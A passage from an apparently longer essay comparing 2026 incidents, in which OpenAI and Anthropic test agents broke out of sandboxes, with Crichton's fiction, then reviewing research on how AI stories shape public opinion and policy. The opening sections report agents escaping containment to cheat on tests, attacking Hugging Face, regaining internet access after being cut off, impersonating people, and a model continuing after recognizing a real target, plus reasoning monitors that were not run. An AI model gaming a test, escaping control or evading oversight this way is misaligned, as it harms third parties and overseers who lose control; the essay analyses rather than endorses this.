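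OpenAI's missed warnings look more like Three Mile Island than like a Crichton novel, since no lone expert predicted disaster. One team saw the agents' messages in May, but the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know about them. On June 27 the on-call staff looked at the alert and decided that the test could continue. OpenAI has since moved toward the aircraft carriers' rule. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

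By Perrow's standards, this was probably a preventable accident, not a normal one. Several safeguards failed together, as he would expect, but the system had slack, since nearly two weeks passed between the June alert and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also has monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

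The incident had no villain either. Nobody sabotaged a sandbox or sold its contents, and the agents did not all conspire, since some read the messages, called the activity unethical and refused to join in. Obedience to a badly stated goal is the fictional cause of failure that fits best. Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace told TechRadar that the models needed no malicious intent, since they had a legitimate task and found an unexpected way to do it. The swarm in *Prey* also improves its score in a way its makers did not want.

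Unlike Crichton's companies, which hide their failures, OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that no law required OpenAI to do so. But OpenAI had a strong reason to, because Hugging Face had already gone to the police and the public. Anthropic's disclosure is more impressive, since two of its three victims did not know anything had happened.

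The limited damage is the hardest difference to interpret. Perrow argued that hundreds of chemical plants as dangerous as Bhopal's had produced only one Bhopal because a catastrophe needs a large leak, the wrong wind and many unwarned people nearby, all at once. The US government counted 17 releases in twenty years that could have been as deadly but weren't. The agents were looking for test answers and reached a company that could detect and contain them, but a similar failure that reached a hospital might have ended much worse.

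### Configuration error or loss of control

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to misalignment, and a closed connection would have prevented all three. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems for nuclear plants, takes a similar view of OpenAI's case. She told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure, and that one linked to a software service was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their critical systems. On this reading, the companies used weak containment and the remedy is ordinary engineering.

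Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, sees the incident as a warning about loss of control. He asks what developers should expect of much more powerful models if they cannot contain one this capable. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss of control possible.

Misconfiguration explains how the models reached the outside world better than it explains what they did there. OpenAI's agents found a flaw that even the software's makers didn't know about, rather than using access someone had left open by mistake. And a faulty connection does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its target was real.

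OpenAI came closest to a real loss of control in early July. Its staff removed the agents' stolen access, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, but the agents got back onto the internet the same day. The staff took another eleven days to understand the problem they were trying to fix, and they were still able to stop the tests then.

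## How the stories affect what the public imagines and fears

Some news coverage of the AI incidents of 2026 used imagery from Crichton's stories. In September, TMZ's *A.I. Expert Jeffrey Ladish Compares Rogue Bots to 'Jurassic Park' Raptors* (2026) reported this comparison by Ladish, who works on AI safety. It also said researchers were having a "Jurassic Park" moment while agents got "smarter, bolder, and harder to contain".

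A comparison like this could affect a reader in three ways. It could lead the reader to picture a piece of software as a clever animal testing a fence. It could change what the reader thinks is likely, for example by making loss of control seem more probable. Or it could change what the reader supports, such as a law requiring companies to isolate the models they test.

A story can change what people imagine without changing what they expect to happen or what policies they want. Someone can picture the raptors in detail and still think that real AI systems will stay contained. It is also possible to want strict rules while thinking an escape very unlikely, because an escape would do so much harm. If people often mention *The Terminator* when they talk about AI, that shows where their images come from, but it is weak evidence that the film has changed their forecasts or their politics.

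### How a story could change someone's mind

Researchers who study the influence of fiction often start with absorption, which they call transportation. An absorbed viewer stops keeping a distance from the story and has little attention left to question it. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which the most absorbed people were more likely to adopt beliefs that matched the story and thought more highly of its hero. If absorption matters most, a single gripping film could change a viewer's mind.

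Long exposure would work more slowly, leading people who watch television for years to see the world as television shows it. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) notes that some researchers look for this effect in total viewing, while others expect it to be stronger within a genre such as science fiction.

The stories may also affect people's expectations because they are easy to recall. People answering a question tend to rely on whatever comes to mind first, and a famous film comes to mind quickly. It could influence their answers even if they don't believe it or haven't seen it, as long as they know the plot.

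A fantastic setting may weaken a story's influence on what people believe. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes research in which people used information from stories to answer real-world questions, but did so less often when the story took place in a fantastic world. Crichton probably weakens this protection by surrounding his inventions with real research, computer printouts and reading lists.

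### Generalizing from fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, made the best-known objection to learning about AI from stories. In a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", he complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people often replied by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

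Yudkowsky thought that people reasoned as if the events in films had happened on another planet much like Earth, and so counted as a precedent. He did not think they mistook films for prophecy, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date on which Skynet starts its nuclear war in the Terminator films. But films are also poor precedents, because a screenwriter makes the events up and chooses them to be exciting.

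He also pointed out that stories can't express uncertainty. A writer has to choose one outcome and fill in the details, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to many. The details make a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a plot has ten steps, and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

Rejecting a story may not fully undo its influence. Someone who thinks *The Terminator* is exaggerated may start from its killer robots and tone them down, when it would be better to start from what engineers know about real systems. They would still expect robots that want to kill people, but fewer of them or at a later date.

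Yudkowsky's objection to treating fiction as evidence also applies to people who think AI is less likely to destroy humanity because *The Terminator* is silly. He is himself among the most pessimistic writers about that risk.

It does not rule out checking a story's reasoning against the world, as a reader can do with the animal count in *Jurassic Park*.

### What people can picture

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, separated what people imagine from what they expect more carefully than most researchers have. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or engineering. Half of the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and half in 2024 and 2025. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the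 student expected.

Students readily described bad futures, including robot dictatorships, civil war between people and machines, and a world in which nobody needs humans any more. Many named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third of the students, including one who described a distant bad future as "Like the Matrix!", used a title as shorthand and assumed that the interviewer knew the plot.

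The students described good futures in much less detail than bad ones. They hoped for better healthcare and safer countries but often could not say what life would be like. Their bad futures transformed the whole of society, but most of their concrete ideas for good ones only added conveniences to present-day life, such as robots that wash the dishes or houses that obey spoken commands. Only a few students mentioned a hopeful picture from science fiction.

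Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They think students lacked narrative templates for a good future, meaning familiar story outlines that they could fill in. The bad templates also influenced students who were not fans of science fiction. Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked the genre, but 50 referred to it without prompting. Seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them still mentioned it. One student told the interviewer, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

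Few of the students took the films as forecasts. Six said that science fiction was entirely unrealistic, and two said it was highly realistic. Most of the others thought it exaggerated real problems. They considered the worst outcomes improbable and tended to place them 100 to 200 years away.

By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or similar programs and relied less on films. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. A few thought the new programs made the films more plausible, while others thought using AI showed how much the films exaggerated.

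These interviews are good evidence that films supply images, at least among young, educated people in one city, but weaker evidence that films cause the gap. A disaster may be easier to describe than a good society because it can be a single event, whereas a good society needs working schools, courts, jobs and much else. Students might find it just as hard to describe a wonderful future for farming or medicine. Researchers could test this by repeating the interviews about a technology that appears in few famous films.

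People also mention films more readily in a long conversation about terrible futures than in answer to a quick question about AI. When Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind about AI, only 11 percent mentioned science fiction. Thirty-five people named *The Terminator* or Skynet and ten named HAL or *2001*, while 554 mentioned robots.

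### Raptors and "rogue" agents in the news

OpenAI's agents had already got out of their tests when Ladish compared them to raptors. He was therefore not using fiction as evidence that such an escape could happen, which is the fallacy Yudkowsky describes. The comparison makes a known event easier to grasp, but it may also lead people to imagine features that the event lacked.

The comparison with raptors fits the agents' persistence. In Spielberg's film, the park's warden explains that the raptors attack the electric fences in different places, looking for weak points. OpenAI's agents likewise got back onto the internet after staff had shut them out. The comparison fits the agents' motives less well, because they were trying to cheat on a test, not hunt people.

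The film's image of clever predators leaves out the part that staff play. In Crichton's novel, staff overlook the dead fences, and at OpenAI, staff let a test continue after an alert. A reader who knows only the film will probably miss this resemblance and conclude that the danger lies entirely in the animal.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, similarly objected to the word "rogue", calling it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is good for clickbait headlines but obscures many important issues. He took the incidents seriously, and described agents that impersonated people, but he argued that a word for a disobedient person or animal poorly describes what the software did. "Rogue" suggests rebellion, which is the cause of failure in most of the famous films about AI, even when the agents were pursuing a goal their developers had given them.

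### Surveys of viewers

It is much harder to show that films change what people think is likely than to show that people mention them. Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. Asked what comes to mind when they think of AI on screen, 647 chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots. Asked what AI can do, 624 said it could replace human jobs, but only 228 said it could take over the world.

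Among respondents, 47 percent called the portrayal of AI in *Westworld* realistic and 34 percent called it unrealistic. For the *Terminator* films, the figures were 35 and 49 percent.

The researchers then compared people who thought entertainment media depict AI realistically with people who thought the opposite. The percentages below come from the researchers' published counts and exclude people who took neither side.

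| Belief about real AI | Among those who find screen AI realistic | Among those who find it unrealistic | Odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% | 4.0 |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% | 2.8 |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% | 1.3 |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 0.6 |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 0.5 |

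Nader and colleagues describe the first group as nearly four times more likely to see themselves in an affectionate relationship with an AI. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares how many people in each group agreed for each person who disagreed. In percentages, 42% of the first group agreed, a little under three times the 15% in the other group.

The result on takeover matters most for stories of lost control, but it is also the least reliable. A standard test on the printed counts gives a p-value of about .19, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five. The researchers report .005, or one time in 200. People who said they got their information about AI from entertainment were also no more likely than others to believe in a takeover.

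In the table, people who found screen AI realistic were more optimistic than those who did not, and they worried less about jobs and surveillance. This is surprising if films make people afraid of AI, but these people may have had helpful robots in mind.

Even a strong link in a survey like this would not show what caused it. Films might persuade people that AI can take over the world. But people who already believe this will find *The Terminator* more realistic, so the belief could come first. A third factor, such as age or an interest in technology, could also explain both answers.

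Brewer and colleagues partly solved this problem by questioning the same people twice. Of the 1,936 adults they surveyed in March 2020, 1,205 answered again that autumn. Both times, the researchers asked whether people supported developing AI, paying for AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4 and checked whether watching science fiction predicted how a person's score changed.

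There was no clear link between viewing and support. Each step up in viewing, on a scale from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, went with a rise in support of 0.02 points, well within the range of chance. Allowing for sampling error, the difference between the lightest and heaviest viewers was probably between a loss of about 0.1 points and a gain of about 0.2. The link with technology news was clearer, as people who followed it almost daily gained about 0.3 points more than those who rarely did.

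In the first survey, people who described AI as a danger out of control, or as a threat to jobs or privacy, supported it less, by about 0.26 points. People who mentioned a science fiction film or character were no less supportive than anyone else. It seems that people can think of Skynet and still want more AI research.

The link between watching science fiction and support varied with people's other habits. Heavy science fiction viewers who never talked about technology had a predicted support score of 2.65, compared with 1.77 for those who talked about it regularly. Brewer and colleagues suggest that menacing films make better conversation than friendly ones. Among people who followed technology news closely, however, heavy viewers were more supportive than people who watched no science fiction. Together, the three combinations of habits tested explained less than one percent of the differences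 in people's final scores, and the researchers warn against making too much of these results.

Surveying people twice shows whether the viewing they reported in March came before the change in their views by autumn. But other differences between science fiction fans and other people could still explain that change. The surveys also covered only six months. Most adults had seen HAL or the Terminator long before 2020, so the surveys wouldn't have detected any change those films caused in childhood.

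### Experiments with films and phrases

An experiment can test cause and effect by randomly assigning what people see. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran one on public attitudes to autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public. Young and Carpenter tested whether the phrase or the films affected people's attitudes.

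In a study described in Good Authority, a political science publication, researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. This technique, called priming, involves bringing a subject to mind before a question to see whether the answer changes. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" in the survey changed people's answers.

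Neither the phrase nor the priming changed opinion across the sample as a whole. But the most devoted science fiction viewers opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and their opposition was even stronger when the questions about films came first.

The greater opposition among fans is only a correlation, like the survey results. Fans' reaction to the order of the questions is better evidence, because the order was assigned at random. It also fits the idea that ease of recall matters, since a reminder can only bring back what a person already has in memory. But fans were a small part of the sample, so a few unusual answers could noticeably change the result.

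Young and Carpenter found no overall effect of priming, but they can rule out a large effect more confidently than a small one. An experiment that compares two groups of 500 will often miss a difference of less than about nine percentage points. People's own explanations of their views give another reason to doubt that films explain public opposition. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill.

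Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a whole film, either *Robot & Frank* (2012), about an aging jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, or a science fiction comedy from the same year with no robots in it. The students then answered questions about robots that care for old people, and did so again about two weeks later.

The robot film gave students a much clearer idea of what such a robot might do. They scored one point higher than the other group on a five-point scale, and the difference had hardly shrunk two weeks later. But they were not clearly more willing to use one. Their average was only 0.16 points higher on willingness, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time.

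Appel and colleagues nevertheless report that the film increased willingness indirectly. They traced a chain of three links. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point, each point of clarity went with 0.38 points more of a feeling that robots fitted the student's own life and principles, and each point of that feeling went with 0.79 points more willingness:

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30

The chain is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look, because random assignment supports only the first link. The other two are correlations, and students who already liked robots might have scored high on both. The researchers suggest that the overall difference was smaller than 0.30 because a clearer idea of a robot nurse may attract some people and put others off. The experiment therefore shows that a film can give viewers a lasting image without determining whether they will like what it depicts.

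*Robot & Frank* is a gentle film, and a story like *Westworld*, in which robots kill the guests, might have a different effect. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that films about the dangers of human hubris could produce more negative results.

Dark fiction has changed political attitudes in experiments that were not about AI. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) tested the effects of stories such as *The Hunger Games*, in which young heroes rebel against a cruel elite. Their three experiments included 272 adults recruited online and more than 700 people of college age. They reported in Good Authority that people who had just read or watched part of such a story were seven or eight percentage points more likely to say that violent rebellion could be justified and that violence is sometimes necessary for justice.

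Jones and Paris also ruled out two simpler explanations. Violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no evil government, did not produce the effect. Real news reports and footage of Thai police using tear gas and water cannon against protesters did not produce it either. The researchers concluded that the story's lesson mattered, not just its violence. They found no sign that the stories made people trust politics less or feel more helpless.

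The evidence on *The Hunger Games* is the best here that fiction can affect what people support, but it applies to AI only indirectly. The story may have changed people's moral views about when rebellion is right without changing how likely they think tyranny is. If Crichton's stories work the same way, they might make people quicker to blame managers who ignore a warning without much changing their view of the machines. An experiment on *Jurassic Park* would have to measure both effects.

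### Warnings that are not fiction

Critics of frightening AI stories often also object to frightening predictions. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that popular culture distracts the public from what AI can do now, and that talk of superintelligence and human extinction may draw attention away from more pressing problems.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the second complaint. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants saw five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about either AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

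The catastrophic headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. There, people also thought present harms more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen.

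Longer reading can have a stronger effect, at least for an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", changes how readers see it. It made little or no difference among more than 700 readers. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about severe risks from AI.

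The 97 Doomsday readers kept in the analysis became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing, meaning the answers fit a real change that many times better than no change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI, although the articles concerned catastrophic risks.

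The first of these changes is the most convincing, because the researchers asked the same question before and after the reading. For safety testing and loss of control, they asked different questions each time, in a fixed order, so the wording may account for part of any change. They also compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, and some readers may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

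Warnings presented as fact changed opinions about AI in both studies, whereas reminders of killer-robot films did not change opinions in Young and Carpenter's sample as a whole. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether people discount fiction, since reading several pages of argument is a much stronger treatment than ticking off films on a list. Jones and Paris compared fiction with news and found that fiction had the larger effect. That result may not apply to AI, because their news came from a distant country, while an article about AI concerns the reader's own future. A fair test would show one group a film about AI escaping control and give another a factual account of a similar escape.

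### Misled or critical audiences

Ed Finn argued in The New York Times that stories about killer robots are "a dangerous way to think about A.I." because they influence decisions about how such systems should work. Young and Carpenter wrote their summary partly as a reply to him. The sociologist Jenny Kitzinger had earlier defended audiences against similar criticism. According to Vicsek and Pinter, her British research on biotechnology found that most people used science fiction films to illustrate a point, not as a simple guide to what would happen.

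The evidence on AI mostly supports Kitzinger's claim about beliefs. The students in Budapest constantly named films and then explained why the films were wrong. A few became more hopeful about AI because they found the portrayals so one-sided. In one of the discussion groups that Nader and colleagues held before their survey, a participant said that doomsday was realistic but would look nothing like *The Terminator*. The participant expected an AI that was "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another" to ruin the world by accident while trying to optimize some product. This fear of a badly stated goal, rather than a rebellion, is closer to what went wrong in OpenAI's tests.

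Finn's side has a stronger case about imagination, because people can reject every detail of a film and still be unable to picture an alternative. Vicsek and Pinter argue that this matters politically, because citizens who cannot describe a good future with AI will find it hard to demand one and may let companies define it for them. They recommend exercises in which people agree on a future they want and work backward to the steps that would lead there. They acknowledge that it is uncertain whether these exercises would have any effect beyond the sessions themselves.

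*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans' strongest concern about AI science is that it will have unintended consequences, and that their views did not improve between 2024 and 2025 as more of them used AI. Worrying about unintended consequences doesn't require believing in killer robots, and it is much closer to *Jurassic Park* than to *The Terminator*. The similarity doesn't show that the concern came from Crichton, since people could easily have learned it from social media, the news or their own computers.

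Fiction may also make a real danger look like a fantasy. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* quotes a member of the public who first learned of AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and thought it belonged to "a fantasy world". Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss genuine concerns because they resemble film plots. Many of their students placed the worst outcomes one or two centuries in the future, which gives them little reason to act now.

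That judgment may be sound for a war between humans and robots, but it is much less sound for loss of control in general, which can begin with a faulty internet connection or an alert that tired staff ignore. A person who knows the danger only from *The Terminator* could read about such an incident and not recognize it as an example of the same danger.

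## Whether the stories have influenced policy

A story can affect policy without changing public opinion if one powerful person takes it seriously. Journalists have told several anecdotes of this kind, in which a president watches a film and a new policy follows. Four conditions would make such an anecdote good evidence of influence:

1. Somebody who shaped the policy knew the work.
2. The action came afterwards.
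3. The action fits what happens in the work, and not just its general subject.
4. Without the work, the action would have been less likely or would have come later.

An anecdote usually covers only the first two. The fourth is the hardest to establish because nobody can rerun history without the film. The best substitute is to check what officials were already doing and whether they had heard the same warning from someone else.

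### WarGames and computer security

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a machine at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. He starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war, and the machine nearly launches real missiles. The film shows two dangers: an outsider can break in, and the Air Force has replaced the officers who launch missiles with a computer it cannot stop.

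*WarGames* opened on June 3, 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters, had arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan. He said in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that the Reagans used to come to his parents' dinner parties.

*‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reports that Reagan recounted the plot at length the following Wednesday, at a meeting with members of Congress about arms talks. He asked John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of telecommunications and computers.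 It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the leading role in protecting the government's systems and some role in the private sector.

Vessey could answer quickly because specialists already knew about the problem. His question went to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA and knew that it was breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned about networked computers in 1967, sixteen years before the film brought that warning to the president. Ware had also advised the screenwriters. When they asked whether an outsider could dial into NORAD, he told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends.

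David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this "The WarGames Effect". He told MEL Magazine that scientists often advise filmmakers hoping to win attention or money for a problem. For example, advisers on the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted people to stop laughing at the subject.

Kaplan presents Reagan's question as the start of the process that led to NSDD-145, but an internal NSA history attributes the directive to Soviet interception of American communications, poor security at the Moscow embassy, the exposure of John Walker's spy ring, and worry about computer break-ins. It says that National Security Council staff under Kenneth deGraffenreid pushed hard for the NSA's involvement, and its account of the directive does not mention the film. The list of causes is not entirely reliable, since the FBI arrested Walker eight months after Reagan signed the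 directive.

The government had also been moving in this direction for years. In 1976, President Ford's administration told the NSA to help protect private networks from Soviet interception (Aftergood, 2012, *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications*). The Pentagon opened a computer security center in January 1981.

The most useful evidence on timing is an early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a CIA cover note dated September 7. According to the note, deGraffenreid had gathered a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, twelve weeks after the screening at Camp David. The note warns that including computers significantly changes the directive's scope and that the NSA's role in it is controversial.

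Reagan's staff might well have revised the 1977 directive without *WarGames*. The film's influence is most plausible in the revision's coverage of computers, which was new and disputed and would have been easier to defend when the president had just asked about computer break-ins. But the final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), opens by observing that the old distinction between telecommunications and computing has begun to disappear, which would be reason enough to cover both. Congress was also interested in computer security. In 1985 testimony, the congressional watchdog GAO referred to a House subcommittee's April 1984 report on the subject.

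*WarGames* probably led to the policy being adopted sooner and with a president's backing, but the United States would probably have developed a computer security policy without the film.

The film may have influenced legislation more directly. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that members of Congress showed clips from it at hearings on the first federal anti-hacking bills in 1984, and that someone described it as a realistic picture of the threat. Those bills led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. In 1987 Congress overrode much of NSDD-145, because many members did not want an intelligence agency in charge of civilian computers. The film had helped put computer security on the agenda, but it gave no guidance on who should be responsible for it.

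These measures all deal with the break-in. The film's other danger, a machine with authority over nuclear weapons, had no clear effect on policy. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters, says that both superpowers later took systems offline and put more people in the loop, but he gives no evidence that the film was the cause. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, thinks the film reinforced Reagan's wish to get rid of nuclear weapons. But he says no film changed Reagan's policy on them, because Reagan had formed his views well before.

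### Prey and the nanotechnology act

*Prey* came out in November 2002, a few months before the House began work on a bill to fund nanotechnology research. On April 9, 2003, the House Science Committee held a hearing on how the technology might affect society. The briefing paper for members, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), has a paragraph on the novel and credits it with reviving the debate. One witness, Vicki Colvin of Rice University, brought up the novel herself. Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that she called its scenario chilling and then described it as science fiction.

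Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, was the member most worried about the distant future. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reported that warnings from scientists and from writers such as Crichton had prompted his questions. He and Chris Bell of Texas asked the committee to reserve 5 percent of the research money for studying social and ethical effects, the same share as in the Human Genome Project. The committee rejected this, but the Congressional Record (2003) shows that it accepted their amendment requiring annual reports on such work. It also added a study of the implications of "nonhuman intelligence" to the bill, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003).

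President George W. Bush signed the final law, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, in December 2003. It ordered a study of whether the country needed standards or guidelines on several subjects, including self-replicating machines and their release into natural environments. It also required the research program to consider the possible use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity".

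A self-copying machine loose in the environment is close to the plot of *Prey*, but Crichton was not the only person to have described one to Congress or the public. Eric Drexler had done so in the 1980s, and the president of his Foresight Institute, Christine Peterson, testified at the April hearing. Bill Joy's article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" had appeared in Wired in April 2000. The committee's briefing paper introduces Joy's article first and says *Prey* brought "Bill Joy's concerns to a wider public".

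Public unease also predates the novel. The same briefing paper quotes a National Academy of Sciences review from earlier in 2002, which said that speculation about nanotechnology, much of it "wildly uninformed", had already captured people's imagination and caused some fear. In March 2001, a government workshop had called for research on nanotechnology's social effects.

The Act would be stronger evidence of Crichton's influence if it addressed a swarm that hunts or a company that hides the swarm's release, dangers that are in *Prey* but mostly missing from the nonfiction. The clause on self-replicating machines mentions neither, though it does list defensive technologies, which Drexler had long recommended. The clause on artificial intelligence is even further from the novel. Sherman talked to The Hill about brain implants, engineered humans and self-aware computers that might replace people,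 which sounds much more like Joy.

Langdon Winner, the political scientist who wrote *Autonomous Technology*, was the one person at the hearing whose influence on the bill can be traced. He suggested in his testimony that panels of ordinary citizens should help assess the technology. Winner (2003), in *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress*, reports that four weeks later the House debated two versions of such a proposal and adopted one. No comparable evidence links *Prey* to a particular clause of the bill.

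The novel may have influenced policy indirectly, through legislators who did not believe it but thought that voters might. Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that bad public perceptions had already hurt nuclear power and genetically modified food. Nick Smith, a Michigan Republican, supported research on nanotechnology's social effects partly because it would weaken groups that portrayed the technology as too dangerous to pursue.

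Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie's telephone survey of 1,536 Americans, published in 2004, did not find the panic over nanotechnology that legislators may have feared. Most respondents knew little about the technology, but they felt more hopeful than worried and expected its benefits to outnumber its risks. The risk they most wanted to avoid was losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices. *Prey* might have encouraged this worry, because its swarm begins as a military camera, but people could easily have had the same worry without the novel. Because the survey covered the whole public, it is also weak evidence about the novel's readers, who may have been more alarmed than everyone else.

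### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013 and seeks a ban on autonomous weapons, has a name that sounds like a film title. In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter examined whether fiction was behind the campaign by interviewing leading campaigners in depth and observing them at important events.

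She found that fiction had not led them to the cause. They used it to ease conversation, since a joke about a film gives a diplomat and a campaigner something in common before they discuss the laws of war. They also used it in public. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, published "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" in 2014. In May of that year, just before an informal UN meeting in Geneva of experts on the weapons, she published "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

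Interviews are less reliable here because campaigners accused of scaremongering with films have a good reason to deny that films influenced them. Carpenter's observation of their events helps, because it is harder to keep up a pretense for days among colleagues. But observing the events cannot show what first interested someone in the subject years before.

The campaign's history supports her conclusion. Several of its leaders had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster bombs, and they brought the same concerns about civilians and accountability to a new weapon. The landmine campaign won its treaty in 1997 without a famous film about landmines. The US Defense Department was also ahead of the campaign, issuing a directive in November 2012 that required that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

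This case also shows a weakness in the first condition. Nearly every diplomat in Geneva knew what the Terminator was, including those who opposed a ban. When everyone knows a work, a policymaker's familiarity with it doesn't explain why they supported one side.

### Biden and Mission: Impossible

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and directed federal agencies to work on standards, labels for AI-generated content, privacy and civil rights.

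Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, reported that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't been worried about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

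People have since repeated the anecdote as though the film had produced the order. Reed did not claim this, and most of the article suggests otherwise. Biden's science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings, and his Cabinet had discussed it at two more. In June, before the film opened, Biden had questioned civil society groups about AI in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. Reed said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech, and was both impressed and alarmed. The article attributes the order's emphasis on labels to Biden's concern about such fakes.

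The order overlaps with the film in two places. The Entity imitates the voice of one of the hero's friends, and Biden wanted to stop criminals from using imitated voices to defraud older people. The order's definition of the most dangerous models also includes those that could evade human control by deception. But voice fraud was already a real crime, and in May hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a public warning about extinction. Anyone drafting the order could have taken both concerns from the news.

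The film's most likely effect was on Biden's sense of urgency, which would be almost impossible to detect in the text of his executive order. Any effect on the law was short-lived, because President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

| Case | Did a policymaker know the work? | How well does the action fit the story? | Would it have been less likely otherwise? |
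|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | Yes, and Reagan asked about it | Well for the break-in, not for the machine in charge | Probably slower, but likely in some form |
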